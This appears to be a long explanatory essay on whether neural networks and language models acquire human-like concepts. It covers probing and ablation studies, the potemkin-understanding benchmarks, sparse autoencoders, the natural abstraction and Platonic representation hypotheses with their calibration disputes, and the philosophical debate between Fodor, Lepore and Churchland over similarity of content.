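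A derivative describes the effect of a very small step. To see what a larger one does, researchers change the vector and let the network finish its computation. If $v$ has length 1, they can add some amount $\alpha$ of the concept or remove it altogether:

$$h_{\text{added}}=h+\alpha v,\qquad h_{\text{removed}}=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

For the robin, $h\cdot v$ is 4.8, and removing the "feathers" direction turns (4, 3) into (1.12, −0.84). The bird score falls from 3 to about −1.6. Extrapolating from the derivative of 0.2 gives a fall of less than 1, so the effect is much larger than TCAV's near-zero value suggests. But the new vector has a negative entry, which a layer that replaces negative values with zero could never produce. A network's response to a vector that never occurs in normal use may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

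A convincing test also requires the change to have a specific effect. If the direction stands for feathers, removing it should make the network less likely to classify the robin as a bird, but shouldn't affect whether it can tell a car from a bus. Removing a random direction of the same size is a useful comparison, because any large enough disturbance will change some answers. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on two features, and their changes to the hard feature met this standard.

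*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses a case from a much larger model. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and had it complete a sentence about which other symptom to ask about. Its first choice was "visual disturbances", which is a sign of preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder the prompt had not named. The researchers had found a feature inside the model that seemed to stand for preeclampsia. When they suppressed it, the model's first choice became "decreased appetite", which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile-duct disorder. This is strong evidence that the model used the concept of preeclampsia in this answer, because a doctor who had ruled out preeclampsia might make the same change. It doesn't show that the model would reason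 the same way about other patients.

A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret. In another example from Queloz and Beckmann, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about John and Mary visiting a shop, which stops just before the name of the person John hands a drink to. The model fills in "Mary" using attention heads that copy the name from earlier in the sentence. If researchers suppress one of these heads, others in later layers take over. Queloz and Beckmann also cite a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, while discouraging the reuse of connections found in earlier searches. It found several sets with little overlap. A concept can therefore matter to a model even if no single part of the model is essential to that concept, and removing one direction may leave several copies behind.

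Researchers can also change the input. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, GPT-2 learned to reliably tell positive film reviews from negative ones. But replacing an actor's name with one that usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind often reversed its answer. The model had relied on the names, and testing it on ordinary reviews would not have revealed this.

### Defining a concept and applying it

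Outsiders usually can't inspect the vectors of a commercial model, but they can check whether its answers about a concept are consistent. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions, called a *keystone*, can rule out. If a model can misunderstand in ways no person does, it may answer the keystone correctly and still get the concept wrong. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

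The keystone task was to define the concept. Seven models each defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fell under the concept, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme requires the first and third lines to rhyme. But when it completed a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

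The table shows how often the models failed on concepts they had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification figures so that guessing would score 1, but the table gives them undoubled.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
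| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Each model generated only one example per concept, so small differences in the middle column may be due to chance.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize a definition they cannot apply. It also criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look worse, but it wrongly halves all three columns when only the classification figures had been doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about memorizing. When they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. But they did not give the tasks to people. Instead, they offer examples of mistakes that a person who understood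 the concept would supposedly not make. This argument is reasonable for "out" and "soft" but less so for the psychology items, which came from posts on a Reddit forum. The study shows that these models often misapplied concepts they could define, but without a human error rate it doesn't establish that people never do the same.

Queloz and Beckmann accept the findings but dispute the name, since a model that can explain a rhyme scheme and spot a bad rhyme has more than a façade of understanding. The mechanism for rhyming may be absent when the model writes, or it may be active but outweighed by other mechanisms. They cite work in which a model almost always failed to balance parentheses until researchers amplified its more reliable mechanisms, and then it was nearly always right. Wrong answers alone can't show whether a mechanism is absent or outweighed, so a behavioural test can't replace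 a causal one.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify it. The two answers were inconsistent about 11% of the time overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a larger set of related tasks in which each model judged its own output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce a valid example and 0.67 when they had to produce an invalid one. The 11% from 2025 corresponds to 0.78 on the same scale, so the results show no clear progress, although the two tests used different concepts. GPT-4o, the least consistent model in the earlier test, came close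 to perfect agreement on several of the new tasks, so scores like these evidently depend a great deal on the concepts and the wording.

A more basic limitation of self-consistency is that a model can apply a wrong concept consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their self-consistency scores with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The pattern across models may not be general, since there were only ten, but it is a reason not to equate self-consistency with correctness.

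The newest models do well at following a definition given in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that gave a familiar term a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. This test is easier than the potemkin tasks because the prompt supplies the definition, so the model doesn't have to make what it writes consistent with a definition it gave at another time.

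A model could pass all these tests and still understand a word differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what people and 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, draw on to ground the meaning of abstract words. The best models' answers had a correlation of only about 0.33 with people's, compared with about 0.91 between people. Larger models did not reliably match people better.

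### Features found without labels

Probes and TCAV start from a concept that a person has named. A *sparse autoencoder* instead looks for directions that a network seems to use, and leaves people to work out afterwards what they stand for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's vectors from a few active *features*:

$$z=\max(0,\,W_eh+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_dz+b_d,\qquad L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

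Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length 1, and $z_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ in $h$. There are usually many more features than entries in $h$, but the last term penalizes activity, so only a few are active for any one input. This is useful because a single unit of a large network tends to respond to many unrelated things.

Some of the resulting features closely resemble human concepts. Queloz and Beckmann mention one in a language model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in paraphrases and in pictures. When researchers pushed the model's vectors along this feature's direction, its output kept returning to the bridge. The preeclampsia feature came from a related method, which imitates a network's computation instead of rebuilding its vectors. But features rarely match concepts one to one. Researchers used a single label, such as "preeclampsia" or "Texas",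 for a group of features with slightly different contents that played the same role.

The penalty on total activity can make features differ from human categories. Suppose a network represents a penguin as $u+w$, where $u$ is a direction shared by all birds, $w$ is specific to penguins, and the two have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both at a strength of 1, for a total activity of 2. A single penguin feature along $(u+w)/\sqrt2$ rebuilds the same vector with an activity of only 1.41. Training can therefore favour a "bird" feature that is active for robins but inactive for penguins. Researchers call this *absorption*. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate this feature most would see only birds and might not notice that penguins are missing.

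Comparing features with human labels can reveal such gaps. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) records whether each feature is active on each image and measures the match with a labelled attribute by the $F_1$ score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{images with both the feature and the attribute}}{\text{images with the feature}+\text{images with the attribute}}$$

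Suppose that 40 of 100 photographs show feathers, and that a feature is active on 50 photographs, 30 of them with feathers. Its score is 60/90, or 0.67. A feature active on every photograph would score 0.57, so 0.67 is less impressive than it may seem. The method can also score several features together. If a second feature adds 8 of the feathered photographs that the first missed and 2 without feathers, the pair scores 0.76. Combining features allows for concepts that an autoencoder has split across several features, but the more features one may combine, the easier it is to match any attribute.

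A feature that tracks sky could also score well for feathers, since birds and sky often appear together. The same paper therefore adds a test with images that differ in exactly one attribute. A feature for feathers should change in the right direction when only the feathers change, and stay the same when only the background changes. Passing would show that the feature follows the human concept, but researchers would still have to suppress the feature to find out whether the network relies on it.

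## How much human-like structure appears without being built in

A language model developed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge through ordinary training, without anyone training it to do so. If ordinary training regularly produced human-like concepts, researchers would have less reason to collect millions of similarity judgments or to label the wings of crows. Several writers have given reasons to expect that it does, and there is now a fair amount of evidence to test those reasons.

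### Why learners might arrive at the same concepts

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, suggested that for a given task and kind of data there is a best way to organize the data, and that learning will naturally lead to it. People and AI systems with similar tasks and data would then tend to acquire similar concepts, even if they learned by very different methods. He pointed to word vectors such as those for "king" and "queen", but granted that they come from text that people wrote. In a later comment he added that the argument also assumes that the same organization is best for brain cells and digital computers, which he thought unlikely to be literally true, and that the human brain has evolved something close to it. People combine sight and touch in a nearly optimal way, but Sotala expected the brain to do worse at things it had not had time to evolve for, such as abstract mathematics.

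John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is based on the structure of the world rather than the learner's task. He writes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much smaller than a full description. To predict how a gas will affect its surroundings, one needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. He claims that a wide variety of learners will converge on such summaries, and that the summaries are the concepts people already use.

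A reader replied to Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one, as rival schools in science seem to show. Wentworth expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete. A learner's goals may affect whether it has the concept TREE, but there should be no continuous range of concepts that are almost TREE. He compares this to clustering, where different procedures draw slightly different boundaries around the same few groups. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique that also formally proves several of his results, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The mathematics could be right about some variables even if most human concepts are not among them.

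Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the claim for two agents, A and B, that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when A's latent must be a function of B's. Suppose that the observations fall into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that A's latent can be worked out from either part alone, while B's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common:

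$$\Lambda_A=f(X_1)=g(X_2),\qquad P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda_B)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda_B)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda_B)$$

Once $\Lambda_B$ is known, $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So $\Lambda_B$ fixes $\Lambda_A$. For example, if someone tosses a bent coin 10,000 times, the coin's bias can be estimated almost exactly from either half of the tosses, and once the bias is known, one half gives no further information about the other. Any agent whose latent accounts for the link between the halves must therefore have the bias in some form. The example relies on the theorems' tolerance of small errors, because each half gives the bias only approximately. The theorems don't show that BIRD is like a coin's bias in this way, or that two trained networks make the same predictions to begin with.

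In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if one network learned from images and another from text, and that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Unlike Wentworth's hypothesis, theirs does not refer to human concepts. The shared model might contain the concept BIRD, or it might divide animals up in a way no person would.

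### How human-like ordinary language models are

The most direct test is to give a model the tasks that people did. Ramidi and Scharp describe a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of the 1,854 THINGS objects, comparing people with ChatGPT-3.5, which reads only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. The researchers applied SPoSE, the method that had produced the human dimensions, separately to each group's choices and obtained a stable space of 66 dimensions each time. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, including "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The models' vectors agreed strongly with the human ones and also matched activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places.

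The readable dimensions are weak evidence of human-like structure because they are partly a product of SPoSE's restrictions. The number 66 isn't much evidence either, since 35 dimensions had predicted people's choices almost as well. The agreement between the vectors is stronger evidence, because nothing in SPoSE forces two sets of choices to agree. But both models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which describes robins and penguins in human terms, so the agreement may come partly from their training text.

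*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models agreed strongly with people on dimensions such as emotion, but less well on how people sense a thing or what they do with it. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. The gains extended to touch, which a picture doesn't show directly. But the two models differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the images caused the gains.

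Studdiford and colleagues compared many more models to find which features of design and training are associated with human-like similarities. They scored 77 models, ranging from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, by each model's Procrustes $R^2$ with the human vectors. They examined each feature separately, then put all of them into one regression, which explained 78% of the variance in the scores.

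| Ingredient | Relation to human-likeness on its own | Coefficient with the others included |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher (t = 5.11) | 0.13 |
| Width of the feed-forward blocks | r = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Width of the token vectors | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Maximum length of the input | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | None (t = 0.34) | −0.102 |
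| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | Not significant |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | Not significant |

*Instruction tuning*, which trains a model to respond to requests, was the strongest predictor. It was also a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the analysis on 213 emotion words. The paper's abstract also lists attention head size among the strongest predictors, but it was not significant in the full regression. Model size and the amount of training text also lost their apparent effect, presumably because larger models tend to be wider and have more of everything else.

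The result for instruction tuning has two possible explanations. Tuning may reorganize a model's concepts, and the researchers do observe that tuned models group items from the same category more tightly. Or it may only make the model better at answering the question. The vectors come from the models' answers, so a model that represents lions and tigers as similar but answers erratically would look less human-like. In the few model families with checkpoints from successive stages of training, the score rose after training on example answers and on preferences between answers, and changed less after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. This pattern fits either explanation. The study is also purely correlational, as the researchers acknowledge.

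The negative coefficient for images may not contradict the finding about GPT-4, although it seems to. The suite contained few multimodal models, and a model can learn more about how things look or feel without changing which of two objects it rates as more similar to a third.

Models also matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and better on typical members of a category than on unusual ones. Agreement tended to be lower for words with several meanings, such as "bat". Among image networks, agreement depended heavily on the training data. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that networks trained on ImageNet's labels were clearly the worst on a dimension related to animals, while networks trained on images with text represented it well. On triplets where a model of human choices predicted very consistent answers, the ImageNet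 networks made many errors and the image-and-text networks almost none. This fits the later finding by AligNet's researchers that standard vision models often miss broad categories. Ordinary training can therefore produce a good deal of human-like structure, but the networks that show the most of it learned from words, which already reflect human categories.

### Shuffling the pairs

The Platonic hypothesis needs different evidence, showing that networks resemble one another more as they improve. Some evidence suggests that images and text share structure. Ramidi and Scharp describe a method by Schnaus and colleagues that matches image categories to words without examples of correct pairs. It pairs them so that the distances between images fit the distances between words as closely as possible. On one set of ten categories, checking all 3,628,800 possible assignments gave up to 100% correct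 matches. A faster version classified 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

This shows that the structures overlap but doesn't show that the overlap grows. Huh and colleagues tested for growth by comparing vision and language networks of different sizes on 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. They took the best similarity score over all pairs of layers, and these scores rose with the capability of the language model.

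Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of such a rise can appear without any growth in real similarity. One cause is width, because of linear CKA's bias towards long vectors. For two sets of random noise with $n$ items and $d$ independent entries in each vector, it averages about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 items, that chance level is 0.43 for vectors of 768 entries and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192. Larger networks usually have longer vectors, so they would seem to converge even if they had nothing in common. Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of vector length, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

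Depth is the other cause. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to choose from, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a *permutation*, a random reshuffling of which caption goes with which image. After the shuffle, the photograph of a robin might belong with a caption about a bus. Each network's vectors are exactly as before, so their width and spread still contribute to the score, but no real correspondence is left. The researchers shuffle the items 200 times, recompute the score each time, and add the original score to the list. The 191st of these 201 scores, counting from the lowest, becomes the threshold $\tau$, which unrelated networks exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

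$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

Suppose a pair of narrow networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, and a pair of wide ones scores 0.92 with a threshold of 0.90. The calibrated scores are 0.27 and 0.20, so the wide pair now scores lower than the narrow pair. To correct for depth, the researchers apply the same shuffle to every layer, search again for the best pair of layers, and build the threshold from these maximum scores.

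Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language network. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The same contrast appeared between video and text networks. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are, and call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis. It refines the Platonic hypothesis more than it refutes it, because networks with the same distances between items would also have the same neighbours. Linear CKA also still shows a trend after calibration, though a much weaker one.

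### What survives

Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap compares only nearby items and ignores the size of the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these two differences matters. To compare networks over the whole set of items without using the size of the distances, it uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. For the earlier vectors of the robin, the penguin and the bat, the tree links the robin to each of the other two. Doubling the second entry changes the robin's nearest neighbour but leaves the tree unchanged.

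The proportion of links that two networks' trees share also rose with model size, after calibration, in the same 204-pair setting. You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well, by giving each shared link a weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{t}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two networks and $t$ sets the tolerance. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for $t=1$, 0.39 for $t=0.1$ and almost zero for $t=0.01$. As $t$ went through these values, calibrated agreement on the trees dropped to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5% of its original level. Agreement on neighbours dropped almost identically. Some drop is inevitable, since a smaller $t$ can only lower the weights. The more informative result is that the increase with model size also flattened out. You and colleagues therefore argue that networks converge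 on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole set, and much less on distances.

A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the trees add less than they seem to. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the item's shortest possible link. In the networks they tested, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement was greater in larger models.

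They also question whether calibration was right to remove the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best score tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, even if a different layer produced the best score. Suppose a large model's best layer scores 0.60 and has a threshold of 0.30 on its own, while another layer has a threshold of 0.50. The best layer would get a calibrated score of 0.43 if judged by itself, but calibrating the maximum across layers gives about 0.20.

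Within four families of language models, Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's size and the similarity of its representations to those of vision networks, using centered kernel alignment (CKA).

| Language models | Raw trend | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

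When they calibrated the scores at a fixed layer instead, in the middle of the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence on distances remains an open question. The fixed-layer results do not establish the Platonic hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which the researchers had not predicted. The results also depend on how one prepares the vectors. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer turned from positive to strongly negative for both nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA.

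The amount of agreement is also modest. Koepke and colleagues had reported that neighbour overlap between vision and language networks collapses on larger sets of items unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues found the same drop, with the two networks sharing a median of 9.1% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 256 images but only 0.85% in a set of 16,384. They attribute at least part of the drop to a finer test, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set. The networks may agree that a robin belongs with other small birds but disagree about which photographs of small birds are nearest. Relative to chance, the overlap was higher in the larger set, at about 14 times the chance level compared with about 2.3 times in the smaller one.

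### Agreement between models and agreement with people

None of the 204 pairs includes a person. If two networks each correlated at 0.9 with people's similarities, they would have to correlate at 0.62 or more with each other. But two networks can correlate at 0.9 with each other and not at all with people. Inferring human-like concepts from convergence among networks therefore requires something like Sotala's extra assumptions about the brain.

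Networks may also share structure because people made their data. Even a vision network trained without labels learns from photographs that someone chose to take. Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic reading partly because all the available data come from human activity on Earth, so the shared structure might be local to those conditions. That possibility weakens the case for a universal structure but makes human-like concepts more likely, at least in systems that learn from human data.

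Direct comparisons with people don't clearly show learning systems steadily approaching human concepts. Ramidi and Scharp cite a study by He and colleagues that recorded brain responses while people listened to stories. The similarities between responses to different words had correlations of only about 0.06 with those from FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with, and 0.09 with those from ELMo, which takes the sentence into account. Low correlations are unsurprising because brain recordings are noisy, but these are far from showing a shared structure.

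Among the open models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, usually had more human-like similarities (r = 0.74). The trend did not extend to the much more capable GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on the benchmark but matched the human similarities less well than several open models with far lower scores. FastText also matched them notably well, though it is tiny by comparison and cannot answer questions.

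## Whether similar structure is enough for shared concepts

A language model could match people's similarity judgments perfectly and still not have the concepts people have. A concept has *content*, meaning what it is about, and two systems could have the same distances between their concepts even if those concepts are about different things. Philosophers argued about this gap in the 1990s using networks with only a few units, and their arguments apply equally to large ones.

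### When two spaces count as the same

Paul Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in the brain's activation space that matter to how the brain functions. Each neuron's activity is one coordinate of this space. He contrasts this with the view that concepts are word-like symbols in an inner language. On his view, two thoughts have similar contents if their positions are close. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, say this would explain why people largely agree about what is similar, why they recognise a word faster just after a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

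In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked when two people's spaces count as the same. The vector (4, 3) might stand for a robin in one network and a kettle in another, so comparing positions makes sense only within one space. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions and, if the dimensions carry meaning, only if they mean the same thing in both spaces. But then a proposal meant to explain when two concepts have the same meaning depends on knowing when two dimensions do.

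The question was part of an attack on *meaning holism*, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. If holism is true, what someone means by "dog" depends partly on what they mean by "light bulb", so people who differ about one thing may mean something different by every word. Fodor and Lepore argued that this would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that only some connections belong to a word's meaning. Being an animal might be part of the meaning of "dog", while being loyal is only something people believe about dogs. Philosophers call this the analytic–synthetic distinction, and Fodor and Lepore deny that it exists.

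Laakso and Cottrell accept that the meaning of a representation depends on its relations to other representations. But they think one can compare those relations across two spaces without knowing what the dimensions mean.

### The colour-naming networks

Laakso and Cottrell's method is an early form of representational similarity analysis, based on straight-line distances. To test it, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs were measurements of light from each sample at different wavelengths, presented in four codes, as if to four species with different eyes. For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights. The table compares each code with the first.

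| Code | How it describes a sample | Correlation between the inputs | Correlation between the trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 measurements, each a number from 0 to 1 | – | Above 0.87 |
| Gaussian | Each measurement as a bump of activity over five units | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
| Binary | Each measurement as eight zeros and ones | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's number in the list | Close to 0 | Somewhat lower |

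Networks trained on the same code correlated above 0.87 for every code. Networks trained on different codes correlated above 0.8 when both codes were among the first three. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that systems with different "sensory organs" can represent the world in similar ways.

The agreement across codes is less impressive than it looks because the first three codes were already correlated before training, though Laakso and Cottrell had expected them to differ. Only the sequential code was truly different, and even it carried some information about colour because the list was ordered by colour, starting with the reds.

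The shared labels also produce some agreement. If each unit's activity lies between 0 and 1, the activities of three units give a point in a cube. Suppose that two networks each map every colour to a different corner, chosen at random and independently of the other network. About a fifth of all pairs of samples share a colour and are at distance zero in both networks, while all other pairs are at least 1 apart in both. The expected correlation between the two networks' distances is then about 0.8, although the networks have in common only which samples share a colour. Real networks separate colours less sharply, but the example shows how much of a high score could come from learning the same labels.

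A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using the sequential code and a fuller version of the real code with 61 measurements. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the distances in the hidden layers had an average correlation of 0.93 between networks of different sizes trained on the same code, but only about 0.3 between networks trained on different codes. The hidden layers were not simply copies of the inputs, since their distances correlated only weakly with those in the inputs (0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one).

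Laakso and Cottrell think the likely reason for this low figure is that these networks had less training than those in the first experiment. The figure is still a problem for their claim that they can measure similarity of content. If networks that have learned to name the same colours correlate at only 0.3, either they have different colour concepts or the measure fails to detect the ones they share. The experiments are good evidence that networks of different sizes reach similar arrangements when they learn the same task from the same inputs, but much weaker evidence about systems with different senses. Churchland nevertheless called the results a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

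### Four jobs for a theory of meaning

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similarity of content would be of little use even if someone could measure it, and that Churchland had no way to measure it. They supported the first claim by listing four jobs a theory of meaning should do.

The first is to specify when a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead, and a theory gets this result by specifying whom "Nixon" names and which property "is dead" expresses. If the theory instead assigns "is dead" a range of similar properties, these could include lying comatose on one's deathbed, and the sentence might then be true while Nixon is alive. Requiring only rough truth doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

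This argument works against a theory that words stand for ranges of similar things. But a defender of similarity can say that each person's concept applies to a definite set of things, and use similarity only to compare different people's concepts. If one person's BIRD covers all birds and another's leaves out penguins, "Penguins are birds" is true as the first person understands it and false as the second does, yet the two concepts are still very similar.

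A theory should also explain how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of sentences, since people can understand new sentences. Fodor and Lepore argue that a word must contribute the same meaning wherever it occurs, not just a similar one. In their example, "cat" is similar in meaning to part of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" is not similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion.

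The example shows that similarity doesn't carry over from one step to the next, but it was meant to refute a different rule, that anything similar to part of a word's meaning is also similar to part of the meaning of any phrase containing the word. The example doesn't test that rule, because neither of its sentences contains the other. If "leopard" contributes the same meaning everywhere, the rule is true. The problem arises in a language where "leopard" means something slightly different in each sentence, because small differences could add up. A theory can avoid this by requiring sameness within one mind and only similarity between minds. But the sameness requirement is demanding for networks, since a language model's vector for "leopard" changes with the sentence around it.

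The third job is translation. There are infinitely many sentences to translate, so a finite set of rules has to build translations up from pairs of words, such as the French *chat* and the English "cat". If the words in each pair are only similar in meaning, the sentences built from them may not be. For example, "almost all" is close in meaning to "all", but "almost all trains stop here" can be true when "all trains stop here" is false. This makes it risky to translate word by word from approximate pairs, but it doesn't rule out approximate translation, because a translator can also check and correct whole sentences.

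Finally, a theory of content should support explanations by belief and desire. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a shop sells diamonds will, other things being equal, go to the shop. Fodor and Lepore point out that this explanation fails if the desire is for a diamond but the belief is about something merely similar, such as an imitation diamond. They add that telling similar situations apart is a large part of what minds are for, because a landscape with a tiger can look much like one without.

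This is a good argument for sameness of content within one person's reasoning, but similar content can be enough to predict what someone else will do. A jeweller whose concept of a diamond is similar but not identical to Monroe's can still predict that she will refuse an imitation. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, observes that even a thorough holist can say what identical content would be, accept that it never occurs in practice, and use similarity to explain what different people have in common. On Laakso and Cottrell's measure, identity would be a correlation of exactly 1.

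But the prediction depends on the *respect* in which the concepts are similar. If both concepts link diamonds with rarity and price, the jeweller will predict correctly. If they agree only about how diamonds look, the jeweller may expect her to accept the imitation. Fodor and Lepore regard this as the principle behind all their examples: things can be identical without qualification, but they are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which. Graded content may therefore be enough for prediction when the concepts are similar in the respects that affect the choice, but we can't tell whether they are from a single score for hundreds of items.

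### People with different beliefs

Suppose two people think of Nebraska in the same way, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. In Fodor and Lepore's terms, the first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. They argue that similarity between concepts in such different spaces is undefined. People can also give different weights to a dimension they share. One person might think being well read is important for philosophers but not for engineers, and another might think the reverse. Fodor and Lepore ask what principle could determine how similar these people's concepts are.

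Their other example is an objection to Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can fit inside a larger one. One person represents rocks only by how hard, dark and heavy they are. A second person agrees on all three but also has dimensions for being alive and being abstract, and thinks rocks are very much alive and rather abstract. The two people's concepts match on every dimension they share, yet it would be odd to call the concepts similar.

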